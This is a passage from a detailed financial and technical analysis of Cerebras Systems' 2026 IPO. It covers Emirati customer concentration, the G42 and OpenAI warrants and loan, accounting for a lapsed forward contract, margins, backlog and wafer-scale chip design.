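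Export controls could also prevent Cerebras from delivering machines to a willing buyer. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, tightened the licensing rules for exporting advanced chips to a group of countries that includes the Emirates. Cerebras disclosed in its 2024 filing that it had a licence to send G42 its CS-2, a machine built around an earlier version of its chip. It hadn't needed the licence, because G42 had placed or planned to place all the machines it had ordered in the United States.

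Cerebras can avoid the licence by keeping the machines in the United States, but it noted in the same filing that the government could change its rules at any time. In January 2024 the bureau proposed making US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some of those that train large AI models. If an export were blocked, Cerebras would be left with finished machines in its inventory and deposits on its balance sheet. Finished goods almost doubled to $70 million in the first quarter of 2026, but that could also reflect preparation for large deliveries.

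Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region is a poor guide to this risk because it is based on customers' billing addresses. Cerebras attributed 75% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to the United States, although 88% came from the two Abu Dhabi customers, so at least $63 million of their purchases must have been billed to American addresses. A year later, it attributed 64% of revenue to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. That was $123 million, almost exactly what MBZUAI spent. The Emirati share of revenue had fallen over the year, but someone reading only the regional figures would conclude that Cerebras had become much more dependent on foreign customers.

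Foreign policy is the risk that would affect both customers at once. The CFIUS review was a mild example, in which worries about China delayed Cerebras's listing for months over a minority stake. A serious dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi could stop sales altogether. There might be little warning in the accounts, because orders, deposits and deliveries could all look normal until the government acted. Without the Emirati customers, Cerebras's revenue in 2025 would have been $71 million. Its operating expenses, which exclude the cost of making its products, were $101 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

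### G42 as customer and shareholder

Argaam Weekend's *Cerebras and G42* argued that G42's role as both customer and investor distorted the figures in the 2024 filing. A company that sells both computers and shares to the same buyer can charge more for one and less for the other. If G42 overpaid for computers by $50 million and received shares at $50 million below their value, it would be no worse off, but Cerebras would report $50 million more revenue and could use that to seek a higher valuation. Nothing in the filings indicates that this happened, but outsiders cannot assume that either price is what an independent buyer would pay.

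G42 also had a reason to place orders before a listing. It was about to own almost 23 million shares, so each extra dollar on the share price would have been worth about $23 million to it.

G42 had given up that purchase by the time of the second filing. Cerebras instead granted it two warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. The first, granted in December 2025, the same month that Semafor noted G42's absence from the list of investors, covered 1,857,516 shares at $0.01 each. G42 exercised it in January 2026. Cerebras granted the second in April, for 1,655,975 shares at the same price, and G42 exercised it that month, just before the new filing became public.

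G42 thus obtained 3.51 million shares for about $35,000. They were worth $650 million at the offer price and $1.09 billion at the close of the first trading day. Judging by the number of non-voting shares outstanding, G42 still held them in mid-June, when they made up about 1.6% of the company.

Cerebras valued the warrants at $302 million when it granted them, using share prices of $82.02 and $90.23. It treats this sum as a discount to a customer and will deduct it from revenue as it makes the related sales, possibly until October 2031. Cerebras had deducted only about $1.3 million by the end of March 2026, so nearly all of the deduction was still to come when the public bought shares.

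The size of the discount depends on how much G42 buys. At its 2025 pace, it would spend about $670 million between April 2026 and October 2031, and the warrants would amount to a discount of 45%. If it spent five times as much, the discount would be 9%. The deductions don't use any cash, but the warrants cost the other shareholders by reducing their share of the company.

The warrants did little to secure G42's future orders, because G42 could exercise both of them in full on the day it received them. The warrants Cerebras gave OpenAI and Amazon mostly take effect in stages, as the customer receives computing capacity or pays for it.

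## What the accounts in the prospectus showed

Cerebras had net income of $237.8 million in 2025 under standard US accounting rules, of which $87.9 million was assigned to common shareholders. By the company's own adjusted measure, it lost $75.7 million. Both profit figures depend on a single non-cash gain of $363.3 million that had nothing to do with selling computers. Before that gain, Cerebras lost $145.9 million on its operations.

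### Three results for one year

Cerebras reported these figures, here in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Cost of revenue | −167.5 | −310.9 |
| Operating expenses | −224.2 | −344.9 |
| Operating loss | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Change in the forward contract liability | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest, dividends and other items | +23.0 | +27.4 |
| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
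| Net income or loss | −481.6 | +237.8 |

Cerebras got from $237.8 million to $87.9 million by dividing the year's profit between preferred and common shareholders. Its private investors held preferred shares, which gave them first claim on the money if someone bought the company and could be converted into common shares. They also had a right to share in any dividend, so accounting rules required Cerebras to split the profit as if it had paid all of it out. Over the year there were on average 91.5 million preferred shares and 53.6 million common shares. Cerebras therefore assigned 63% of the profit, or $150.0 million, to the preferred holders and the remaining $87.9 million to the common holders. This came to $1.64 a share for both classes, but Cerebras did not actually pay the money out. The preferred shares turned into common shares at the IPO, so the split did not affect people who bought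 at $185.

Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gave the correct figure of $87.9 million but called it net income, which is slightly inaccurate.

The adjusted loss also starts from the $237.8 million profit. Removing the $363.3 million gain on the forward contract leaves a loss of $125.5 million. Cerebras then added back $49.8 million of stock-based compensation, the estimated value of shares and options it gave to staff, which reduced the loss to $75.7 million. Removing the gain makes sense, but adding back the stock is more debatable, because it was compensation for work and reduced the other shareholders' stakes in the company. With only the forward contract removed, the loss grew from $80.3 million in 2024 to $125.5 million in 2025, while the reported result went from a large loss to a large profit.

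Tom's Hardware called the reported profit misleading. The newsletter tieout pointed out that Cerebras had concealed nothing, but that a net profit is the figure people repeat. That seems fair, although Cerebras did state the adjusted loss right after the profit when it summarised its results. It gave the operating loss in the tables, not in that summary.

### How a cancelled share sale became income

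A forward contract is an agreement to trade something later at a price fixed now. In May 2024 a group of investors agreed to buy preferred shares in Cerebras for $14.66 each, and G42's part came to 22,851,296 shares. By the end of that year Cerebras estimated that the shares were worth $30.56. It had therefore promised to sell each of them to G42 for $15.90 less than its value:

($30.56 − $14.66) × 22,851,296 = $363.3 million

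Cerebras had to list this sum as a liability because holders of the preferred shares could demand repayment in some events outside the company's control, such as certain takeovers. It also had to re-estimate the liability every quarter and report any change as income or expense. As the shares gained value in 2024, the promise became more costly, and Cerebras recorded a $401.3 million expense. That included $37.9 million for shares that another investor did buy in September 2024.

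G42 had not completed its purchase by the deadline of 15 April 2025, so the obligation lapsed. When a company escapes a liability without giving anything up, the difference between what it owns and what it owes increases, and the increase counts as income, as it does when a lender forgives a debt. The gain in 2025 reversed most of the loss from 2024.

Neither entry shows how the chip business performed. Cerebras recorded a loss in the year its shares became more valuable and a profit in the year G42's investment fell through. Both amounts also depended on a modelled share price, since the shares had no market price. In the second quarter of 2025, Cerebras made a net profit of $309.5 million even though its operating loss, $57.2 million, was the largest of any quarter that year. It made a net loss of between $22 million and $26 million in each of the other three quarters.

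The gain wasn't taxable either. Tax on it at the federal rate of 21% would have been $76.3 million, but the company's total tax expense for the year was $7.1 million.

The cancellation benefited existing shareholders, although the benefit did not appear in the income statement. At the $36.23 a share that private investors paid in September 2025, Cerebras could raise the $335 million it had expected from G42 by issuing about 9.2 million shares instead of almost 23 million.

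In 2024, Cerebras reported a $481.6 million loss, but its operations brought in $452.0 million in cash because customers' deposits rose by $640.3 million. In 2025, it reported a profit, but deposits fell by $285.9 million as it delivered what customers had already paid for, and operations used a little cash.

### Growth and margins

Revenue more than tripled in 2023, almost quadrupled in 2024 and then grew by 76% in 2025.

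| Year | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | 12% |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 33% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 42% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 39% |

The slowdown is less severe than the percentages suggest. Cerebras added $212 million of revenue in 2024 and $220 million in 2025, so it was growing by about the same amount each year from a larger base. The gross margin fell slightly in 2025. That small fall hides two large movements, which appear once revenue and costs are separated by business:

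| | Revenue 2024 | Revenue 2025 | Gross margin 2024 | Gross margin 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $212.0 million | $358.4 million | 35% | 43% |
| Cloud and other services | $78.3 million | $151.6 million | 61% | 30% |

Revenue from cloud and other services nearly doubled from 2024, rising by $73.3 million, but the cost of providing them rose by $76.0 million, so gross profit from this business fell slightly. This was awkward because Cerebras was about to raise billions of dollars, largely to build more cloud capacity.

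The 61% margin of 2024 is a poor benchmark, however, because the category includes support for machines that customers own and the inference service opened only in August of that year. The main drop came in the second quarter of 2025, when the cost of cloud and other services rose from $9.5 million to $24.6 million and the margin fell from 68% to 26%. It fell to 16% in the third quarter and recovered to 21% in the fourth. Cerebras attributed the lower overall margin mainly to data centres for its inference service. Across the company, the cost of leases lasting less than a year rose from $8.1 million to $75.3 million. A data centre costs almost as much to rent half empty as full, so margins should improve as customers arrive. The cloud margin had risen to 49% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million*.

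The hardware margin also rose abruptly, from 34% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% in the third, when sales rose by 38% and costs by only 3%. Part of the year's improvement came from warranties. When Cerebras sells a machine, it sets money aside for repairs and counts that as a cost of the sale. In 2025 it set aside $21.0 million but used $28.6 million, so the reserve shrank from $17.0 million to $9.4 million even though customers had bought many more machines. If Cerebras had set aside as much as it used, most of the improvement would have remained, with a hardware margin for the year of about 41% instead of 43%.

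Gross profit of $199.1 million did not cover even research and development, which cost $243.3 million. Spending on sales and marketing more than tripled, to $70.6 million. General and administrative costs fell by $14.0 million, mainly because Cerebras spent less on lawyers and legal settlements, but a newly listed company can't expect to repeat that saving. Revenue grew faster than costs, so the operating loss fell from 35% of revenue to 29%.

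### What Cerebras expected to get worse

Cerebras warned investors that its reported results would suffer after the listing, for several reasons that differ in how much they matter.

Contra-revenue is an amount a company deducts from its reported revenue because it has given the customer something of value. Suppose a customer pays $100 for computing that costs $60 to provide, and Cerebras has given that customer warrants worth $10. Cerebras collects $100 in cash but reports $90 in revenue, so its gross margin is 33% instead of 40%.

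Cerebras sets the total deduction at the warrants' value on the day it grants them, which was $82.02 a share for those granted to G42 and OpenAI in December 2025. The deductions do not grow if the share price rises, so at the offer price of $185 they reflected less than half of what shareholders were giving up. Cerebras recorded G42's December warrant as an asset of $152.4 million, much like a prepaid expense, and classed $60.9 million of it as current, which implies that it expected to deduct about that much during 2026. Cerebras records the value of OpenAI's far larger warrant in stages, as it judges that each part is likely to take effect and then delivers the related computing.

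Companies often publish an adjusted figure in response to deductions like these. In August 2026 Cerebras reported that its cloud revenue had grown 281% in a year under standard accounting rules and 287% by its own measure, "core revenue".

Cerebras also expected gross margin to be "significantly lower", partly because of pass-through costs. Under the OpenAI agreement, it pays for some data-centre expenses, such as rent and electricity, and bills OpenAI for them. If a business with revenue of $100 and costs of $60 pays a landlord $20 and bills its customer the same amount, its revenue rises to $120 and its costs to $80. Its profit stays at $40, but its margin drops from 40% to 33%.

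Start-up costs are more serious than pass-through costs because they can reduce gross profit in dollars as well as a percentage of revenue. Cerebras has to rent, equip and staff data centres before customers pay for the capacity, and it warned that gross profit would fall on both measures. At the end of 2025 it had committed to future payments of $318.9 million on existing leases and $344.3 million on leases that had yet to begin. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease in Canada for about $2.2 billion. The overall margin had not yet fallen in the first quarter of 2026, when it was 45%, higher than in any quarter of the previous two years.

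The largest single item was a charge of about $370.9 million for employees' stock, which Cerebras expected to record in the second quarter of 2026. The charge exceeds the company's total operating expenses for 2025. Cerebras had recorded almost no expense for employees' restricted stock units because they depended on a listing or a sale of the company, which it had treated as not yet probable. The listing required Cerebras to record the expense for several years' work in a single quarter, with more to follow as employees complete their service.

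The charge uses no cash. It is based on the value of the units when Cerebras granted them, an average of $24.72 for those outstanding at the end of 2025, so it is much smaller than their value at the offer price. But it means the earlier accounts understated staff costs. If Cerebras had listed on the last day of 2025, it would have recorded another $150.5 million of expense, and its operating loss for the year would have been $296 million. Some of that expense was for work done in earlier years. The company's adjusted loss would have been the same, because it leaves out stock compensation.

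### Weak controls and lighter disclosure

These figures came from an accounting department that Cerebras considered inadequate. The company reported material weaknesses in its financial controls for both 2024 and 2025. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed.

Cerebras did not have enough qualified people to review its accounts and apply the rules on revenue, inventory, data-centre assets and employees' equity. These rules are hard for a company of this kind to apply. A single contract, for example, may cover a machine, its installation and up to five years of support, and Cerebras must estimate how much of the price belongs to each. It usually books the machine's share at delivery and spreads the support's share over the term, so a wrong estimate moves revenue from one year to another. Because Cerebras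 has few past sales to go by, it often has no separate market price to check the estimate against.

The other weakness concerned computer systems. Cerebras had not properly separated duties, a safeguard that stops the same person from both making a change and approving it.

Auditors examined the annual figures, and none of these weaknesses shows that the accounts were wrong. Many companies find similar weaknesses while preparing to list. Cerebras said it was hiring accountants and adding controls, but it could not declare the problems solved until the new controls had worked long enough to be tested. The quarterly figures, including the sharp changes in margins during 2025, were unaudited and deserve more caution.

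The rules for emerging growth companies made Cerebras harder for outsiders to judge. Because Cerebras had to provide only two years of audited accounts, it gave revenue and gross margin for 2022 and 2023 but no full income statement for either year. The statement of changes in shareholders' equity fills part of the gap. It shows accumulated losses of $661.6 million at the end of 2023 and $905.3 million at the end of 2025, even after the gain. Cerebras could also disclose less about executives' pay and skip advisory shareholder votes on it. It could adopt new accounting standards later than other listed companies, which makes comparisons with them less reliable.

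For almost two years after the May 2026 listing, Cerebras can publish results without a report on its internal controls from either its management or its auditor. Management must first report on the controls in the second annual report after the listing, due in early 2028. Cerebras will probably have lost its emerging-growth status by then, in which case its auditor will also have to give its first opinion on them.

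## The contracts with OpenAI and Amazon

Cerebras's accounts for 2025 include no revenue from OpenAI, but OpenAI made up most of the company's contracted sales at the end of the year. The companies signed a Master Relationship Agreement in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. People familiar with the deal valued its 750 megawatts at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing (2)* (2026). In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) valued the same capacity at more than $20 billion. The higher figure fits better with the contracted revenue in the audited accounts.

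### What each side promised

Between 2026 and 2028, Cerebras must install machines that draw a total of 750 megawatts, in stages called tranches. OpenAI pays for each tranche for three or four years and can extend the term to five. The $20 billion price works out to about $27 million per megawatt, or $7 million to $9 million per megawatt a year. Once all the capacity is running, OpenAI would pay $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, about 10 to 13 times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025.

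Cerebras describes OpenAI's commitment as "take-or-pay", which means OpenAI owes the fees even if it leaves the machines idle. OpenAI also reimburses some data-centre costs and has some choice over whether Cerebras delivers the capacity as a cloud service or as hardware, which affects when Cerebras can book the revenue.

OpenAI has the option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

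Under its agreement with OpenAI, Cerebras must have a minimum amount of capacity running in a specified number of data centres by each of a series of deadlines. If it is late, or if the service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement. Cerebras depends on landlords and developers to meet these terms. It told investors that some of its data-centre providers had proved unsatisfactory and that it had been in disputes with them.

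The agreement also bars Cerebras from supporting, working with or selling certain products to named competitors of OpenAI. The *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras's April 2026 filing discloses this restriction but does not identify the competitors. Few companies run AI models at a scale that requires hundreds of megawatts, and OpenAI's competitors are probably among them. Cerebras needed a wider range of customers, but it gave up some of the most likely ones to win this order.

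### The $1 billion loan

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1,004.6 million in January 2026 to help it build the capacity. The loan carries 6% interest and matures by the end of 2032. Cerebras is to repay it in equal instalments over three years, starting after it has delivered the first 250 megawatts, but can repay it earlier without penalty.

Cerebras can also repay the loan in computing capacity, hardware or services, and OpenAI waives the interest on any amount repaid this way. If Cerebras supplies $100 million of computing as repayment, OpenAI sends no money, the loan shrinks by $100 million, and Cerebras still earns revenue. In effect, OpenAI has made an interest-free advance payment for the computing.

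By the end of March, Cerebras had repaid $21.6 million of the loan, all in credits. That was more than the $16.9 million of revenue it booked from OpenAI in the quarter, so its first sales under the agreement may have brought in no new cash. It classed another $621.3 million of the loan as current, meaning due within a year, and expected to keep repaying in services. For some time, part of its revenue from OpenAI would therefore be money it had received in January.

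Cerebras recorded $18.9 million of interest expense on this arrangement in the first quarter, an annual rate of roughly 8%, although it expected to pay no interest. Accounting rules treat a large early payment from a customer as partly a loan. The expense reduced profit but involved no cash, and Cerebras added the same amount to deferred revenue, which it will report as revenue when it delivers the computing.

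OpenAI's loan went into a restricted account that serves as collateral, and Cerebras may spend it only on building capacity for OpenAI. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, or if certain other events occur, OpenAI can take control of the account and demand immediate repayment of the remaining principal and interest. Cerebras could then owe up to $1 billion just after losing its largest contract.

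At the end of March, before the IPO, Cerebras had $2.2 billion in unrestricted cash and investments and owed OpenAI $982.9 million. Repaying the debt early would have used up much of that money. The $6.2 billion Cerebras raised in May made early repayment affordable, but it could not replace $20 billion in lost orders.

### The warrant and the price OpenAI pays

Cerebras also granted OpenAI a warrant for 33,445,026 non-voting shares at $0.00001 each. OpenAI could buy all of them for $334. At the offer price they were worth $6.19 billion, but OpenAI can buy them only as it meets, or vests under, three sets of conditions:

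| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, based on a 30-day average share price, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5,574,171 | $1,031 million |
| Capacity reaches its agreed delivery dates, in stages up to 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | $4,331 million |

OpenAI could meet the $40 billion condition without buying anything. Cerebras had 226.5 million shares outstanding in mid-June, so the average price had to exceed about $177, slightly less than the offer price. The shares closed their first day at $311.07, so this part of the warrant probably vested within weeks of the listing.

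Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) noted in April that OpenAI could obtain much of a potential 10% stake without spending the full $20 billion. The loan and the $40 billion condition together cover 30% of the warrant, or 10.0 million shares worth $1.86 billion at the offer price.

Cerebras valued the shares tied to the loan at $82.02 each when it granted the warrant, or $366 million in total, more than a third of the sum it borrowed. A company that could borrow elsewhere would be unlikely to pay that much for a loan alone, so the grant is better understood as part of the cost of winning the whole order.

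The warrant is a discount paid in shares, and its size depends on the share price and on how much OpenAI buys. If the delivery-related shares vest in proportion to capacity, the committed 750 megawatts would bring OpenAI 8.8 million of them, for a total of 18.8 million. If it takes the full 2 gigawatts at the same price per megawatt, it would pay about $53 billion and receive all 33.4 million. On those assumptions, the discounts are:

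| Share price | 750 megawatts for $20 billion | 2 gigawatts for $53 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $82.02 (Cerebras's valuation at grant) | 8% | 5% |
| $99.56 (close on 30 November 2026) | 9% | 6% |
| $185.00 (offer price) | 17% | 12% |
| $311.07 (first close) | 29% | 20% |

At the offer price, OpenAI was in effect paying about $16.5 billion for $20 billion of computing. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI receives the shares over several years and nobody knows what they will be worth by then.

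As with G42's warrants, the other shareholders bear the cost, and they give up the most when the shares do well. In return, Cerebras has a customer with a reason to want it to succeed, which an ordinary price cut would not have given it. Cerebras will deduct the warrant from revenue at the valuation of $82.02 a share, so the deductions can't exceed $2.74 billion even if the shares turn out to be worth several times $82.02.

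### What has to happen before backlog becomes revenue

Cerebras reported a backlog of $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, 48 times that year's revenue, and attributed "a significant amount" of it to OpenAI. Backlog, which accountants call "remaining performance obligations", is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Cerebras's total excludes contracts of a year or less and accounts for OpenAI's warrant, presumably by deducting the part that Cerebras expected to vest.

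Some of the $24.6 billion backlog will bring little or no profit because it consists of data-centre costs that OpenAI will reimburse for the first 250 megawatts. These reimbursements probably explain part of the gap between the backlog and the $20 billion value of the agreement. Cerebras left out the reimbursements for the other 500 megawatts because it could not yet estimate them reliably. Its revenue from OpenAI could therefore exceed the backlog without increasing its profit.

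Cerebras expected to earn most of the money several years after the IPO:

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 2028–2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion |
| 2030 onwards | 42% | $10.3 billion |

Before any of this becomes revenue, Cerebras has to have the wafers made, find buildings with enough power and cooling, install the machines and get them working by the deadline. Its suppliers generally have not guaranteed it long-term capacity, and it buys some components from a single source. It books fees for cloud capacity gradually over the three or four years that OpenAI uses each tranche. OpenAI can ask for later delivery, which would delay the revenue without reducing the reported backlog.

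Cerebras has to commit money long before then. It signed data-centre leases worth about $3.9 billion between January and late June 2026, including the ten-year lease in Canada. If it uses the Canadian site for OpenAI, OpenAI's payments for a tranche could end after three years and would end after five at the latest. Cerebras would then have to find another customer for the rest of the lease. It would probably also need new machines, because it expects its data-centre equipment to last only three to five years.

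A $20 billion contract is also worth less if the customer might run short of money. Cerebras warned that its business would suffer if OpenAI became less able or less willing to meet its obligations, but companies don't reduce reported backlog to allow for that risk.

In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, Burke (2026) called the agreement transformative, but it would replace Cerebras's dependence on its Emirati customers with a larger dependence on OpenAI. If OpenAI accounts for four-fifths of the backlog, it would bring Cerebras about $4.2 billion of revenue a year in 2028 and 2029. To match that, other customers would have to spend more than eight times Cerebras's 2025 revenue each year.

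### Whether the deal is circular

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier and its customer finance each other, because the same money can pass back and forth and make demand look stronger than it is. Cerebras's deal with OpenAI is open to this criticism. Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg, in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, listed OpenAI among the winners from the offering, along with two venture capital firms.

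Cerebras is paying OpenAI to buy from it, which is the basis of the charge. But businesses routinely give large customers discounts, and OpenAI still has to get most of the $20 billion from other sources. On the assumptions above, the shares would have to reach about $1,060 before the warrant covered the whole price of the 750 megawatts.

Critics can add that OpenAI's loan is also paying for the machines it will rent, so the first $1 billion of revenue is partly OpenAI's own money being returned. But borrowing from a customer is safer for Cerebras than lending to one. In the late 1990s, makers of telecoms equipment lent their customers money to buy the equipment, and when the customers failed, the makers lost both the sales and the loans. Cerebras has lent OpenAI nothing, so if OpenAI collapsed, Cerebras would lose future orders and be left with leases and machines, but not an unpaid loan.

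A more troubling possibility is that OpenAI's order pays for itself by raising Cerebras's share price. A large order increases the backlog, which attracts investors, and a higher share price makes OpenAI's warrant more valuable. OpenAI can turn that value into cash because it can require Cerebras to register the shares for resale. By selling the 10.0 million shares tied to the loan and the $40 billion condition at the offer price, OpenAI could have raised $1.85 billion from other investors, $850 million more than it had lent, before Cerebras had delivered most of the computing.

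The best reply to this part of the argument is that OpenAI would still owe the fees for the 750 megawatts after such a sale. The gain is also uncertain. At the closing price on 30 November, the same 10.0 million shares were worth $1.0 billion, about as much as the loan. A falling share price also makes the computing more expensive for OpenAI after the discount, which weakens its reason to take up the option for more.

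An investor can reasonably treat OpenAI's order as real demand, because it would make little sense to commit $20 billion to obtain shares worth $3.5 billion. But critics conclude that the order is poor evidence of what the technology is worth, and an investor can reasonably give it less weight as evidence because OpenAI stood to own part of Cerebras. OpenAI can also run its models on Nvidia chips, and the agreement doesn't show how much it would have bought from Cerebras at full price.

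News outlets have long reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early investor in Cerebras. The prospectus describes the OpenAI agreement among its related-party transactions without mentioning him, and he is not on its list of shareholders with more than 5%. His absence from the list reveals little about the size of his stake, because people who are neither directors nor executives of Cerebras can hold less than 5% without appearing on it. At the offer price, 5% of the company before the offering was worth $1.7 billion.

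Altman's investment in Cerebras is mainly a problem for OpenAI's owners, since he could gain if OpenAI overpaid. Investors in Cerebras are concerned instead that the order might be partly due to the relationship and harder to repeat with other customers. The warrant is some evidence against favouritism towards Cerebras, because it transfers value to OpenAI from Cerebras's existing shareholders, including Altman if he kept his shares.

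### The Amazon term sheet

In March 2026 Cerebras signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A term sheet outlines a deal, and companies usually leave most of it non-binding until they sign full contracts. The binding terms in this one covered prices, exclusivity, minimum capacity, a first lease of several years and a promise by Cerebras to issue a warrant.

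AWS agreed to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres, which no other large cloud company had done. It would lease the machines and make regular payments if they met certain technical milestones. This arrangement should suit Cerebras better than building its own sites, because AWS already has the buildings and the power.

Cerebras described the minimum capacity as a commitment it had made to AWS, so Cerebras must be ready to supply that much, but AWS may buy less. Cerebras would also have to find that capacity while meeting OpenAI's deadlines.

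Cerebras had warned IPO investors that negotiations over the full contract might fail, but the companies signed a commercial agreement on 19 June, five weeks after the listing. MarketBeat (2026) reported that Cerebras's managers described it as a definitive agreement to install the machines in AWS data centres. According to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, the managers planned to launch on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, in the first quarter of 2027.

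Amazon's warrant covers 2,696,678 non-voting shares at $100 each, so it is worth exercising only when the market price is higher than that. At the offer price, the gain would have been:

($185 − $100) × 2,696,678 = $229 million

At the 30 November closing price of $99.56, Amazon would have gained nothing by exercising the warrant, but it has until June 2033 to do so. If it exercises the warrant in full, it will pay Cerebras $270 million.

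Amazon could buy 10% of the warrant's shares from the day it signed. According to Cerebras, the rest vest as Amazon's total payments to it pass certain thresholds within five years. Cerebras did not give the amounts in its quarterly report, so outsiders can't work out the discount as a percentage of Amazon's spending. If another company took over Cerebras, at least 60% of the warrant would vest regardless of what Amazon had spent, which would make a takeover slightly more expensive.

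The criticism of circularity applies much less to Amazon's deal, because the warrant works much like an ordinary bulk discount. Amazon made no loan under these terms, must pay a substantial price for its shares, and can buy most of them only after spending money with Cerebras.

Amazon's firm commitment also appears to be far smaller than OpenAI's. Cerebras's backlog grew from $25.0 billion at the end of March to $25.4 billion in the results it reported in August, which covered the quarter when Amazon signed. New contracts must have added more than $0.4 billion, because revenue earned from old contracts reduced the backlog, and accounting rules can exclude some lease income from the total. But an order close to the size of OpenAI's would probably have raised the backlog much more.

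## How a wafer-sized chip speeds up inference

OpenAI is paying Cerebras for speed. Cerebras told IPO investors that its service answers up to 15 times faster than services running on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. The widest gap in its charts was on Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Cerebras measured its own speed at 2,457 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 164 for the fastest of four large cloud services.

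The speed difference matters most for reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer. At those speeds, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take two minutes on the cloud service and eight seconds on Cerebras's.

### One token at a time

A language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training. To handle a request, it first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens together, and then writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to finish one before starting the next, and it has to go through the model's weights again for each one. A GPU has no room for all those weights beside its processing cores, so it fetches them from separate memory chips for every token.

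The speed of an answer therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, uses a simple formula for the upper limit:

maximum tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and stores each in one byte, for a total of 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so its limit is:

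8,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 114 tokens per second

Cerebras's WSE-3 reads 21 petabytes a second, which is 21,000 terabytes:

21,000,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 300,000 tokens per second

(This model would need two wafers, but the limit stays the same because each wafer reads its half in turn.)

Reading fewer bytes per token raises the limit, though faster arithmetic doesn't. Storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, doubles the B200's limit to 229 tokens a second. Many newer models use only a small part of their weights for each token, a design called "mixture of experts". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. At four bits per parameter, the B200 would read about 2.6 gigabytes per token, and its limit would be above 3,000 tokens a second. Both techniques raise the limit for every chip, but they also make bandwidth less of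 an obstacle, so customers gain less from having more of it.

### Where the bandwidth comes from

A GPU keeps the weights in stacks of memory chips beside the processor. This memory holds a lot, but all the data must pass through a limited number of connections. Cerebras instead uses SRAM, a faster type of memory that sits on the processor. SRAM takes up much more space per bit, so a GPU has room for at most a few hundred megabytes. A whole wafer has room for 44 gigabytes.

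That memory is divided among about 900,000 cores. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) describes the wafer as a grid in which each core has 48 kilobytes of memory and a router connected to its four nearest neighbours. One core reads only about 23 gigabytes a second, less than a typical laptop, but all the cores can read at once, which gives the wafer its total of 21 petabytes a second.

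However, a core can directly read only its own 48 kilobytes of memory. All other data must come through the routers, which pass it from one core to a neighbouring one in one clock cycle. A message between opposite corners of the grid takes about 1,900 steps. Programmers therefore have to divide a model so that most of the data each core needs is in its own memory or close by.

### Making a whole wafer work

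The equipment that prints circuits covers only a small part of a wafer at a time, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Cerebras's wafers, repeats the same pattern across it. Cerebras developed wiring that crosses the boundaries where other chipmakers would cut the wafer into separate chips, and TSMC adds this wiring during normal production. The largest earlier chip that Cerebras knew of measured about 840 square millimetres, while the WSE-3 measures 46,225.

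Size creates a second problem, because every wafer has some defects. A manufacturer that cuts up the wafer can throw away the bad chips or sell them as slower models, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. To avoid this, it makes the cores tiny and includes spares. When testing finds a faulty core, Cerebras shuts it off and uses spare cores and links to restore a regular grid, as described in *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023). Software then runs as if the defect did not exist.

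Small cores limit the area lost to each defect. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives the area of a core as 0.05 square millimetres in the WSE-3 and about 6 in Nvidia's H100. If 100 defects each disabled one core, the wafer would lose 5 square millimetres and a set of H100s about 600. According to the paper, the share of usable wafers should be similar to the share of usable chips in ordinary production, but this is an estimate, not a factory figure.

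Engineers tried to build very large chips long before Cerebras. Gene Amdahl, who led the design of IBM's System/360 computers, founded Trilogy Systems in 1980 to build a chip about six centimetres wide. Trilogy raised about $230 million and planned to use duplicate circuits to work around defects, but it could not manufacture the chip reliably and gave up in the mid-1980s. Tesla later took a different approach for its Dojo computer. It cut wafers into chips, tested them and joined the good ones into a wafer-sized unit. Tesla ended the project in 2025.

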